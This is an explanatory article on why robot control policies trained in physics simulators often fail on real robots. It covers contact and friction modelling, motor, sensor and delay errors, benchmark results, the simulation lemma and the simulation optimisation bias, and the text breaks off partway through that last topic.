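# Why robots that succeed in simulation often fail in the real world

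## What it means to train a robot in simulation

A robot simulator is a computer program that predicts how a robot, and the objects it touches, will move. Researchers use simulators to teach robots skills. A virtual copy of the robot practises inside the program, and engineers then load the resulting control software onto a physical machine, a step called sim-to-real transfer. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) surveys the results, which include four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and racing drones that beat human champions. But the same software often does worse on the physical robot than in the simulator, and sometimes it does not work at all.

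*MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) summarises the method in four steps. Engineers build a simulated environment that matches the real one, express the behaviour they want as a reward, train a policy in the simulator, and run that policy on the robot.

### What a simulator computes

A simulator stores the state of the robot as a list of numbers: the angle of every joint, the speed at which each joint is turning, and the position and velocity of the body and of any loose object nearby. It moves time forward in short steps, typically a few thousandths of a second long. MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter, part of the manual for a widely used simulator, divides one such step into 26 stages. In outline, the program first works out from the joint angles where each part of the robot is in space. It then checks which shapes are touching and makes a list of the contacts. After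 that it adds up the forces and computes how fast every joint is speeding up or slowing down:

a = M⁻¹ (τ + F − c)

Here a is the list of joint accelerations, and M is the robot's inertia, meaning how strongly its mass resists a change of motion in its current pose. The term τ covers forces from the motors, springs, damping and any outside push. F stands for the forces from contacts and other constraints, and c for gravity and the forces that arise from rotation. Once the program has the accelerations, it updates the speeds and positions by one time step and repeats the calculation.

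Most of this is textbook mechanics, but the contact forces, F, are hard to compute. If the program treats two bodies as perfectly rigid and adds friction, finding the exact forces can take impractically long, so every fast simulator approximates them. MuJoCo lets bodies sink slightly into each other, which makes the problem much easier and, its developers argue, suits robots with soft feet and fingertips. Unlike a physical robot, the simulation is also perfectly repeatable. On the same computer and software version, the same starting state and commands always produce the same motion.

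### Policy, reward and return

The policy is the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to make a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, follow joystick commands. At every step, the policy takes in 45 numbers, including the body's rotation rate, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the angle and speed of each joint, and the joystick command. It does not use the robot's cameras. It outputs 12 numbers, a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller converts these into motor torques. The further a joint is from its target, the harder the motor pushes, with some damping to prevent overshoot.

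The policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its internal weights. The software of Zakka and colleagues, which Naik and colleagues adapted, uses a small network, with three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, that runs 50 times a second on the real robot.

The reward guides the adjustment. It is a number that the program computes after every step, and engineers intend it to measure how well the robot is doing the task. For the walking robot, it is a weighted sum. The main terms are largest when the robot moves at exactly the speed and turning rate set by the joystick, and they shrink towards zero as the mismatch grows. Other terms subtract from the reward for slipping feet, high torque and falls. Engineers choose the terms and weights by judgement, and their choices vary a good deal. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025)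 got two humanoid robots to walk with fewer than ten terms, whereas earlier projects had often used more than twenty.

A single step's reward is a poor guide, because a lunge forward may earn a lot now and end in a fall half a second later. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards over a run with later ones discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The r's are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Seo and colleagues used 0.97 for walking, so a reward fifty steps ahead counts about 22 percent as much as an immediate one. For imitating long human movements such as dances, they used 0.99, which makes it count about 60 percent as much. Starting positions and disturbances differ from run to run, so the return that matters is the expected return, the average over many runs.

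Reinforcement learning raises this average by trial and error. The network starts with random weights, so at first the simulated robot twitches and falls over. The policy adds some randomness to its actions so that it tries slightly different things in similar situations. A second network learns to estimate the return that usually follows from each situation. When an action turns out better than that estimate, the algorithm changes the policy's weights to make the action more likely, and when it turns out worse, less likely. Naik and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common algorithm in sim-to-real work. PPO also limits how far any one update can change the policy, because one misleading batch of trials could otherwise ruin a policy that had been improving.

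The reward is the only signal the algorithm learns from. As Zakka and colleagues point out, the algorithm is very good at finding behaviour that scores well, but that behaviour is often odd in ways the engineers did not expect. The engineers then rewrite the reward and train again.

### Why the training happens in simulation

Learning this way takes a great many trials. Naik and colleagues trained their policy for 250 million steps, which at 50 steps a second is about 58 days of uninterrupted walking. With a physical robot, someone would also have to pick it up after each early fall and sometimes repair it. In simulation, the training took around 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card, including three minutes to prepare the code.

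The speed comes almost entirely from running many copies of the robot at once. The card simulated 8,192 of them, all feeding experience to the same policy. Each copy contributed only about ten minutes of walking, so no single simulated robot ran much faster than a real one would have. *UniLab* (2026) describes this kind of massively parallel simulation on graphics processors as standard practice in robot learning and lists half a dozen systems built for it.

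Training in simulation is also safer and cheaper, because simulated falls and collisions don't break anything or hurt anyone. Aljalbout and colleagues add that a simulator can repeat a test exactly, which lets researchers compare two policies under identical conditions. Speed also matters because teams rarely train a policy only once. Seo and colleagues describe the usual cycle, in which a team trains a policy, puts it on the robot, finds an error in the simulator, corrects it and trains again from the beginning. If training a humanoid takes 15 minutes, the team can repeat this cycle many times in a day.

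Sometimes the policy is trained entirely in simulation and then deployed without any adaptation to real data, which *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) defines as zero-shot transfer. Naik and colleagues achieved this with a robot that crossed concrete, asphalt, pebbles, grass and sand in outdoor tests without falling. The navigation paper instead uses a small batch of real images to adjust the vision part of its system.

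### The reality gap and the performance gap

People in the field often use one phrase for two different things. Aljalbout and colleagues separate them. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. Their measure of its physical part looks at situations that occur on the real robot and asks how far the simulator's prediction of the next moment differs from what really follows:

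G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(s, a), T_real(s, a) ) ]

Here s is a state of the robot and its surroundings, and a (no longer an acceleration) is the action taken in that state. T_sim and T_real give the next state in the simulator and in reality, respectively. D is a measure of how much those next states differ, and E is the average over the states and actions that occur in the real world. A similar formula for perception compares sensor readings instead of next states.

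The performance gap concerns one particular policy, and measures how much its results change between the two worlds:

G_perf(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

Here, π is the policy, J_sim(π) is its expected return in the simulator, and J_real(π) is the unaltered policy's expected return on the physical robot. The vertical bars mark the absolute value, so the gap is never negative, even when a policy does better in reality.

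J_real is often hard to compute because a reward may depend on information available only in simulation, such as the exact moment of a collision. Many researchers report success rates instead. In a typical example, *UniBYD* (2025), a project on robot hands, reports success rates above 95 percent in simulation and 62 percent on average on the real robot, a gap of at least 33 percentage points.

A policy that makes a robot fall over immediately in both simulation and the real world has a performance gap of zero, so the gap means little without the real-world result. Still, Aljalbout and colleagues are right to treat the performance gap as the one that matters more in practice, because no simulator can copy the world exactly and a policy may work without an exact copy.

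*Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) describes policies trained to steer Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, to a given point in a building it had no map of. One version of the simulator left out leg physics. Once a second, the policy chose a speed and a turning rate, and the program moved the robot's body directly to where that motion would have taken it. Another version computed leg torques and foot contacts 240 times a second. Although the first version was much less realistic, the policy trained in it guided the real Spot to its goal in all five test runs in a furnished office lobby, along paths similar to the simulated ones. Policies trained with leg physics succeeded in 20 to 60 percent of runs.

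The missing physics did little harm because the policy never controlled the legs. On the real robot, Boston Dynamics' own software did that. But five runs are very few, and the crude simulator was also faster, which allowed roughly ten times as much practice. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of simpler physics from that of more practice.

### Where the idea came from

Conversely, a policy can fail even though its simulator is close to reality. One of the early experiments on the subject, in evolutionary robotics, is an example. Researchers in that field modelled their method on natural selection. They scored a population of robot controllers, let the better ones reproduce with random changes, and repeated this over many generations. Scoring every controller on a physical robot took far too long, which made simulation tempting.

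In *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992), the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it a near certainty that "programs which work well on simulated robots will completely fail on ...". He argued that real sensors give at best a fuzzy approximation of what they are supposed to measure, and that a real machine's movement is very hard to simulate.

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey of the University of Sussex tested this worry in their 1995 paper *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They built a simulator from equations for its wheels and sensors, fitting the constants to measurements from the real robot. In the simulator, they evolved small neural networks for two tasks, driving around an arena without hitting things and finding a lamp. They evolved networks for each task with three levels of random noise: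 none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and double that amount. They did five evolutionary runs for each combination of task and noise level, thirty in all. They then loaded the evolved networks onto the real Khepera and scored, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

| Noise in the simulator | Average match, obstacle avoidance | Average match, light seeking |
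|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Jakobi and colleagues gave these marks by eye, and with only five runs per cell, chance could have strongly affected the averages. The individual failures are more convincing than the averages because the researchers could explain what caused them.

One network, evolved in simulation without noise, could circle the arena forever by always turning through exactly ninety degrees. The simulator reproduced the robot's average responses well, but its main omission, the variation around those averages, was enough to make the network fail on the real robot. The real Khepera never turned through exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off its circuit and ran into objects because the network ignored the sensors on one side.

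Too much noise could be just as harmful. One light-seeking network, trained in a simulator with twice the real robot's noise, drove each wheel from a light sensor on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received too little light to drive the wheels together. In the simulator, noise occasionally pushed both readings high enough to move the robot forward. The real robot mostly jittered from side to side, sometimes backed away into the wall, and scored two out of ten.

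Jakobi and colleagues also suspected that extra noise might blur a simulator's mistakes and so stop controllers from depending on them. Their evidence was inconclusive, but domain randomisation uses the same idea, varying the simulator's physical properties at random during training. They concluded more broadly that simulation could produce controllers that behave almost identically on a real robot, at least one as simple as the Khepera. The Khepera has very accurate motors, and they expected the approach to become impractical rather quickly as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex.

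In *20 Years of Reality Gap*, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) observed that most evolutionary robotics experiments still took place in simulation more than twenty years after the field began, and they saw no sign of that changing. They wanted future simulators to give a confidence estimate with each predicted score, so that the evolutionary search could avoid behaviour the simulator models badly.

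## Where simulated physics, motors and sensors differ from real ones

A simulator can be wrong about how things move, what the sensors report, how the motors respond, and how quickly signals travel between a robot's parts. Aljalbout and colleagues list more than a dozen such sources of error. Some are shortcuts or programming mistakes, which a better simulator could remove. Others depend on details nobody can measure beforehand and would remain even if every equation were correct. Contact between objects produces errors of both kinds and is probably the hardest part of the physics to get right.

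### Coulomb friction and its limits

A robot's finger has no effect on how a cup moves until the two touch. After that, the finger can push the cup but not pull it, and it can stick or slide, so the equations of motion change form whenever a contact begins, slips or ends. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands, points out that this difficulty is inherent in the problem and affects every simulator. Even for a rigid rod sliding on rough ground, the equations have no solution in some positions and several in others.

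For friction, most simulators rely on Coulomb's law. Suppose a block presses on a table with force N and someone pulls it sideways. The block stays still as long as the pull is smaller than μN, where μ, the coefficient of friction, is a number that depends on the two materials. Once the block slides, friction acts directly against the motion with a force of

f = μN

A one-kilogram block on a table presses down with about 10 newtons, so if the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.2, friction can resist with up to 2 newtons. In the simple friction model that simulators use, μ is the same at every speed, in every direction and at every spot on the table.

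In *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*, Yu, Bauza and colleagues (2016) tested these assumptions with an industrial robot arm that slid a steel block over plywood, rubbery polyurethane and two hard plastics, ABS and Delrin, while a sensor recorded the force. The friction coefficient varied from place to place on every surface, including the smooth plastics. It also fell as the block polished the surface, by 22 percent on Delrin and 14 percent on ABS after 100 passes. Speed hardly affected the coefficient on plywood and the plastics, but on polyurethane it rose from about 0.3 at low speed to as much as 1.0 at high speed. Friction on polyurethane was also about one and a half times as strong in some directions as in others.

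Coulomb's law of friction is only approximate because it uses a single number to summarize what happens at the many microscopic points where two surfaces touch. Bauza and Rodriguez therefore expect it to be accurate "at most in a statistical sense" (*A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing*, 2017).

### Shortcuts in computing contact

To save time, simulators simplify Coulomb's law further. In three dimensions, the law allows any contact force that lies inside a cone around the line perpendicular to the surface. Many programs replace this cone with a flat-sided pyramid, which makes the mathematics much easier. *CLASH* (2026), a paper on simulating collisions, points out that friction may then no longer point directly against the motion. With a four-sided pyramid, it can be off by as much as 45 degrees, so a simulated object sliding diagonally may veer to one side where a real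 one would go straight.

MuJoCo is not the only simulator that lets solid objects overlap slightly, and some others push them apart with a spring-like force. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, give the formula that a simulator called Drake uses while two objects overlap:

f = k(1 + bδ̇)δ

Here f is the force pushing the objects apart, δ is the depth of the overlap and δ̇ is how fast the overlap is growing. The constant k is the stiffness of the contact, and b sets how much energy the collision absorbs. For hard materials, k should be very large, but then the force changes so abruptly that the program needs extremely short time steps. Engineers often choose a lower k so that the simulation runs faster. If k is too low, the objects sink too far into each other and collisions last too long.

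MuJoCo softens contacts differently, and strong softening can let an object creep when friction should hold it still. Bullet, a simulator first written for computer graphics, treats objects as rigid. But it calculates contact forces by repeated approximation and may stop after a fixed number of rounds, before the forces satisfy every contact.

Most of these programs also apply contact forces at single points. A real fingertip or rubber foot touches a surface over a small patch, and friction across that patch resists twisting, which friction at a single point cannot do. A simulated box held at two points can therefore swing around the line between them, while soft fingertips would hold a real box steady.

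Aljalbout and colleagues add that simulators usually model the robot itself as rigid too, although real limbs bend and vibrate under load. A policy trained only on rigid objects may also behave unexpectedly when the robot encounters a soft one.

Researchers often don't know how much these shortcuts matter in practice. Abuelsamen reviewed 113 methods for controlling robot hands. The developers who reported how deeply the fingers sank into an object measured it only in a planned or recorded pose, not during the simulated motion that followed.

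The choice of simulator can decide whether the same grasp succeeds. *GS-Playground* (2026) tested this by having a simulated arm grip a cube, a ball and a bottle and shake them hard. The paper's own simulator kept hold of the object in all 90 trials, Isaac Sim and Genesis did so in 60 of 90, and MuJoCo often dropped it. However, the paper was evaluating its own product, and a comparison between simulators can't establish which one is closest to reality.

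Some contact errors are bugs in the simulator. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which a simulated robot places a can in a basket. In one run, the robot released the can inside the basket, and the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single 4-millisecond time step. The can flew out, and the run counted as a failure. On five tasks involving thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included such a jump.

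The fault was in the collision detection of PhysX, the physics engine used in the test. A fixed threshold was too coarse for the small triangles of a thin wall, so PhysX calculated an overlap of about 21 millimetres between objects that were not touching. It then removed the whole overlap in one 4-millisecond step, which required a speed of more than 5 metres per second. With a smaller threshold, no object flew out and the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 before, so the simulator had made the policy look worse than it was.

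### Comparing simulators with recorded impacts

Acosta and colleagues compared three simulators with recordings of 550 real tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They started each simulated toss from the recorded position and speed, and tuned friction, stiffness and damping separately for each simulator to match the recordings as closely as possible.

| Simulator | Average position error (% of cube width) | Average rotation error | Friction coefficient that fitted best |
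|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9 | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 | 21.7° | 0.22 |

The position errors were between 1.3 and 2.5 centimetres, and the rotation errors varied greatly from toss to toss. Drake and Bullet simulated most tosses fairly well, but their cubes bounced too little and occasionally slid when the real cube bounced and came to rest on a different face. The tosses that all three programs got wrong often involved a sliding impact on an edge or corner.

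The researchers measured a real friction coefficient of 0.18 by tilting a surface until the cube slid, but the last column of the table shows that none of the simulators did best with that value. Each seems to have needed a false value to make up for other errors in its contact model, so measuring a real surface carefully doesn't guarantee the best simulation.

Acosta and colleagues also recorded 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, and compared the landings with simulations in Drake and MuJoCo. Over the 50 milliseconds around impact, both simulators closely matched how the robot's hips slowed down. They were less accurate when Cassie landed on the back of its feet. In those landings the simulated robot twisted too sharply, possibly because point contacts can't resist twisting. The researchers concluded that simulators capture the main motion in an impact well enough to help design controllers,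 and that a wide range of contact settings works.

Real impacts also vary from one repetition to the next. In an idealised collision between two flat surfaces, the whole area touches at once and the speeds change instantly. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes how, on real robots, the impact sets off vibrations, one part may touch slightly before another, and the motion just after impact varies unpredictably. The effect is brief, but a controller that reacts to speed readings during it may respond to the vibration.

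A newer comparison, *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of motion. The researchers used motion-capture cameras to record about 1,560 trials with wood, metal, cloth, rope and foam, and measured properties such as friction and stiffness separately. They then recreated 14 types of experiment in Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton. No simulator was accurate for every type of experiment, and the largest errors came from sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and the deformation of soft solids. The researchers set the measured properties but left every other setting at its default, so an expert who tuned a simulator for one task could probably get more accurate results.

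### Can anyone predict a pushed pencil?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks part of this problem has no solution. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he asked listeners to push a pencil across a table with one finger. The pencil moves forward briefly, then turns away from the finger. How it turns depends on microscopic details of the table and the pencil, which touch and separate at different points as the pencil moves. Cameras can't see these points because they are underneath the pencil. Goldberg concludes that nobody can predict the pencil's exact path, even with better sensors or better physics.

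In an earlier version of this experiment, Yu and colleagues had a robot push a square steel block 15 centimetres in a straight line, off-centre so that it would turn, 2,000 times on each of four surfaces. The block's final position had a standard deviation of 3.4 to 11.7 millimetres, depending on the surface. The tracking system was accurate to half a millimetre, so measurement error explains little of this variation. On ABS plastic, the end points formed at least three separate clusters.

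A standard model based on Coulomb friction predicted that the block would travel 98 millimetres along its main direction of motion on all four surfaces. It actually travelled an average of 94 millimetres on plywood and 51 on Delrin.

Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, traced much of the scatter to the direction the block faced on the sheet. The 2,000 pushes were identical only relative to the block. After each push, the robot dragged the block back towards the middle of the sheet, but the block didn't always end up facing the same way. If friction is stronger in some directions than in others, as it can be along and across the fibres of wood, a block that starts at a different angle will follow a different path.

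Ma and Rodriguez fitted a curve that predicted the result of each push from the block's starting angle alone. The table compares the original scatter in the results with the curve's typical error.

| Surface | Scatter in main direction | Error with starting angle known | Scatter in rotation | Error with starting angle known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plywood | 8.6 mm | 3.4 mm | 4.7° | 2.1° |
| ABS | 5.3 mm | 3.2 mm | 3.2° | 3.0° |
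| Delrin | 3.2 mm | 1.6 mm | 1.3° | 1.3° |
| Polyurethane | 11.4 mm | 1.6 mm | 4.5° | 1.1° |

Most of the apparent randomness disappeared on polyurethane, but knowing the angle did little or nothing to help predict rotation on the two plastics. The researchers fitted the curves to the same pushes they used to measure the errors, so predictions of new pushes could be somewhat worse. They attributed the remaining scatter to uneven patches and wear.

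Goldberg is right about the exact path, but these results narrow his claim. A model that includes the direction of friction can predict much of what looks random if someone has measured the surface first. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has no such measurements, which is why Ma and Rodriguez call the variation "explainable but inevitable in practice".

Some pushes are also much less predictable than others. Bauza and Rodriguez repeated many different one-centimetre pushes 100 times each. Some moved the block to nearly the same place every time, while others left it scattered over a wide area or in one of several distinct places. The scatter was typically between 10 and 40 percent of the expected movement, and the same kinds of push tended to be unreliable whatever the surface. A model they trained on real pushes had about half the squared error of a standard analytical model and estimated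 how much the result of each push would vary. A simulator could use such estimates to produce realistic variation, but it still couldn't predict exactly where the next push would leave the block.

Errors of a few millimetres are harmless when a robot slides a box across a table, but in a delicate grasp, Goldberg says, an error of one millimetre in where a finger touches often determines whether the robot holds the object or drops it. His solution is to choose movements that work despite the uncertainty. For example, a hand can surround an object so that it can't escape, then close, much as a funnel guides rice into a jar without anyone predicting the path of each grain.

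### Wrong values, simplified shapes and time steps

A simulator can use the right equations but have inaccurate values for a robot's physical properties. Engineers may know a robot's total weight but not how that weight is distributed within each limb or how much friction each joint has. If the simulated arm is lighter than the real one, a policy trained on it will push too gently and the real arm will stop short of its target. If the simulated arm is heavier, the real one will overshoot.

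*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a grasping experiment that compared policies trained with different simulation models. Eight of ten policies trained with the model that best matched real data succeeded in a real grasp, while none of those trained with the worst model did. The survey adds that friction and softness matter a great deal when a robot handles objects, but less when it moves through free space.

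Better measurement can correct many of these values, but it can only partly correct contact settings, as the cube tosses showed. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026), a project on training a robot with both real and simulated data, calls its contact settings "effective simulation parameters, not measured material constants".

Simulators also simplify shapes. To save time, they usually check for collisions between rough stand-ins, such as spheres or boxes, instead of detailed models. If the stand-in for a mug has no hole in its handle, a simulated finger can't pass through. If a stand-in leaves out a protruding bolt, the real robot may hit the bolt on a path that looked clear in simulation. More detailed shapes would remove most of this error but would slow the simulation.

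The time step also introduces an error. A common way to simulate a falling object is to update its speed at the start of each step and use that speed for the whole step. This overstates how far the object falls by gth/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, t is the time since release and h is the length of a step. After half a second, a real object has fallen about 123 centimetres. The simulated one is 2.5 centimetres too low with steps of 10 milliseconds, and half a centimetre too low with steps of 2 milliseconds. Small errors like these can accumulate over a long task.

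Shorter steps or better integration methods fix this only up to a point. Acosta and colleagues simulated the cube tosses with steps of about 0.7 milliseconds and found that shorter steps did not make any of the simulators more accurate. The remaining errors must have had another source, most likely the contact models.

### Motors, batteries and delay

In many simulators, a motor immediately produces exactly the torque the software commands. In a real motor, the torque takes time to build up. Gears have a little play between their teeth, so when a motor reverses, it turns briefly before the joint follows. Very small commands may produce no movement. In robot hands driven by cables, the cables stretch, so a finger may not return to the same position after moving one way and then back.

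Real robots usually have additional software between the policy and the motor. Manufacturers build in filters, speed limits and current limits to protect the hardware, and often keep the details private. Aljalbout and colleagues note that general-purpose simulators leave this layer out because it differs from one manufacturer to another. A policy that moves smoothly in simulation may then jerk or vibrate on the real robot, particularly in slow, precise movements.

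Simulators also commonly leave out the battery. The torque a motor can produce depends on the battery's voltage, which drops when the robot draws a lot of power and also varies with temperature, charge and age. A jump that works with a full battery might fall short with a nearly empty one. The shortfall is worst when a policy runs the motors close to their limits.

Then there is delay. A sensor takes time to produce a reading, the computer takes time to choose an action, and the command takes time to reach the motor. Suppose a joint is turning at 10 radians per second and its angle reading reaches the policy 20 milliseconds late. In that time the joint has turned

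10 rad/s × 0.020 s = 0.2 rad

or about 11 degrees. If the simulator had no delay, the policy learned to treat every reading as current, so it now acts as though the leg or arm were 11 degrees behind its true position. The policy of the walking robot described earlier ran 50 times a second, so at that rate 20 milliseconds is one whole step of the policy.

Delay can also make a robot shake. When a joint swings back and forth, the controller damps the swing by pushing against the motion. If the joint swings five times a second, each cycle lasts 200 milliseconds, so a 20-millisecond delay makes every correction a tenth of a cycle late. For part of each cycle, the motor then pushes the joint in the direction it is already moving. With a longer delay or a faster swing, the corrections can strengthen the vibration instead of damping it.

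Real delays vary, and wireless messages sometimes fail to arrive. Both are harder to simulate than a constant delay, which engineers can easily add once they have measured it. Many robots also slow to a safe stop when they lose their connection, and some will not move past virtual walls that engineers have set. A policy trained in a simulator without these safety features may handle them badly.

### Cameras, lidar and noise

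Simple simulators produce images as if through a perfect pinhole camera, without the blur, distortion and flare that real lenses add. Many digital cameras also record an image row by row, so fast-moving objects appear slanted. More advanced graphics reproduce some of these effects, but a policy may still depend on details of simulated images that real images lack.

Small errors in a camera's position also matter. *Getting Out and Getting Back* compared two ways of working out where a robot's wrist camera sits. Relying on the design drawings left points in the image off by an average of 6.44 pixels. Calibrating the camera with photographs of a checkerboard reduced that error to 0.85 pixels.

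A room's lighting changes during the day, and better calibration can't prevent that. Goldberg describes robots that worked in his laboratory in the morning but failed when a sponsor visited in the afternoon, because the light had changed slightly. Glass and shiny metal cause sensors even more trouble because they bend or reflect the light that the sensors rely on.

Depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in an image, work poorly in bright light and often leave gaps around the edges of objects. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, which simulators typically trace as thin lines. A real beam spreads as it travels, and the strength of its reflection depends on the surface's material and angle. Dark or slanted surfaces may return little light, so an obstacle that is obvious in simulation can be faint or missing in the real data.

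Simulators commonly add random errors to sensor readings, often making each error independent of the last. That makes sensors look more reliable than they are, because independent errors largely cancel out when readings are averaged. If each of 100 distance readings has a typical error of one centimetre, their average will usually be within a millimetre or so of the truth. But if a shiny surface makes every reading a centimetre too long, the average will be a centimetre too long as well.

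Real sensor errors are often correlated from one reading to the next. A robot's rotation sensors drift gradually, and satellite positioning can be wrong for as long as signals bounce off a nearby building. The Khepera experiments showed that the amount of simulated noise should match the amount on the real robot. The simulation also needs to match how errors persist over time and depend on the surroundings, which is much harder to measure.

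### Wear, weather and people

A simulator that matches a robot today may not match it next month. Gears loosen, rubber feet wear smooth and motors behave differently when hot. The robot's surroundings also change. Goldberg, who co-founded a company that makes package-sorting robots, says that cardboard boxes swell in hot, humid weather. Their sides bulge, so suction cups no longer seal against them and a robot that worked yesterday stops working. Engineers could simulate a worn gear or a swollen box if they knew about it, but they can't always know how worn a particular robot will be on a given day.

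People are harder to simulate than physics, motors or sensors. Aljalbout and colleagues write that simulated humans usually follow fixed movement patterns and react to the robot in simple ways, whereas real people's behaviour depends on the situation and is often irrational. If simulated people always step aside, a robot trained among them may not learn to stop for someone who stands still. Recordings of real people help with simulating ordinary walking and reaching, but recordings made without the robot present can't show how people change their behaviour in response to it.

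## Why training in simulation rewards behaviour that fails in reality

A policy that works in simulation can fail on the robot even when the simulator's errors are small. Success seems reasonable to expect if one assumes that a simulator that predicts each time step almost correctly will also predict a whole run almost correctly. Under that assumption, any policy's simulated return would be close to its real return, so a policy trained to a very high simulated return would also do well in reality.

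Simulator errors too small to notice in one time step can grow over a run. Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score favours policies that score better in simulation than they would in reality. A simulator that is accurate for ordinary movements can also be badly wrong about the strange ones tried during training.

### How small errors grow

The simulation lemma, which *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits to Kearns and Singh, limits how far a policy's simulated return can be from its real one. Suppose the simulator and the real world give the same rewards, each between 0 and R, and differ only in what happens next. For every state and action, each of the two worlds has its own probabilities for the possible next states. Let ε be the largest difference between them in total variation, which is the most they can disagree about the chance of any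 event. For example, if a foot has a 1 percent chance of slipping in the simulator and a 3 percent chance in reality, and nothing else differs, the total variation is 0.02. The lemma then states that

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)²

The formula adds up the largest possible loss from each step. At each step, at most a share ε of the probability goes to the wrong next state. A robot in the wrong state can lose at most all the reward still to come, which is R/(1 − γ). The loss from one step's error is therefore at most γεR/(1 − γ), with the extra γ because the loss begins one step later. The same error can happen at every later step, and adding up these discounted losses divides by 1 − γ again.

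With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 9.9R. The largest possible return is R/(1 − γ), or 100R, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point per step can change the return by about 10 percent of its maximum. The limit depends heavily on the discount factor. For the same ε, it is about 3 percent of the maximum return at γ = 0.97, the value Seo and colleagues used for walking, and almost 100 percent at γ = 0.999, where the lemma rules out almost nothing.

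*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the standard proof overcounts errors because it lets a run that has already gone wrong go wrong again. The corrected limit is 9.0 percent for γ = 0.99 and about 50 percent for γ = 0.999. The paper also uses a two-state example to prove that no lower limit is possible. For example, a simulated robot might walk forever and earn the full reward at every step, while the real robot has a one in a thousand chance per step of falling over and can't get up again. At 50 steps a second, the real robot falls after 20 seconds on average, although the two worlds look nearly identical at any single step.

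This is a worst case. Most errors don't end a run, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and a policy that senses a stumble can often correct it. Total variation is also a crude measure for robots. If the simulator predicts that a foot will land exactly 10.0 centimetres ahead and the real foot always lands at 10.1, the total variation is 1, its maximum, even if the millimetre makes no difference. Engineers therefore can't use the lemma to calculate how well a particular robot will do, but it does show that long tasks can magnify errors enormously. The version in *Reward-Free Curricula* replaces the largest error anywhere with the average error over the situations that the policy reaches in the simulator, so errors in situations it never reaches there don't count.

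*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) measured how errors grow in a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded data to predict what happens next and can then serve as a simulator. This one predicts the movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, 50 times a second, and each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. Singh trained some models to predict only the next step and others on their own predictions over eight steps. The models trained on single steps were more accurate one step ahead, but after two seconds their errors were 2.6 times as large as those of the other models. When Singh deleted 30 percent of a model's weights, the model kept 90 percent of its skill at one step but only 39 percent at two seconds.

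Better predictions also didn't reliably produce better policies. Singh trained 18 copies of the published model further on new data, and all 18 then predicted more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them produced policies that failed in a separate physics simulator, which stood in for the real robot. The models Singh trained from scratch produced only policies that fell or stood still. A likely reason is that the robot never falls in the published recordings, so a model trained on them has no examples of what bad movements lead to. Singh used no physical robot and tested only one gait on flat ground.

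### Why the winning score is too high

Even if a simulator overrates policies as often as it underrates them, training will still tend to select an overrated one.

Take two policies that are both worth 10 in reality. The simulator misjudges each of them by either +1 or −1, with equal chance and independently. There are four equally likely outcomes. In three of them at least one policy scores 11, and in the fourth both score 9. The better simulated score is therefore 10.5 on average, half a point above the truth. With ten such policies, the best score is 11 unless the simulator underrates all ten, which happens once in 1,024 times, so the best score is too high by almost exactly 1. In general, with n policies, the average overstatement is

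1 − 2^(1−n)

The robot performs no worse here, because all ten policies are equally good and only the predicted score is wrong. But if the engineers add an eleventh policy that is really worth 10.5, and the simulator scores it correctly, at least one of the other ten will almost always score 11 in simulation, so training will pick a worse policy over the best one.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimisation bias. In their setting, engineers don't know the exact masses, friction and other properties of the real system, so they draw n simulated worlds at random from a range of possible values and train a policy on all of them. They define the bias as

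bias = E[ max Ĵₙ(π) ] − max J(π)

Here Ĵₙ(π) is a policy's average return in the n simulated worlds, and J(π) is its average return over every world in the range. Both maximums are over all possible policies, and E is the average over many random draws of n worlds.

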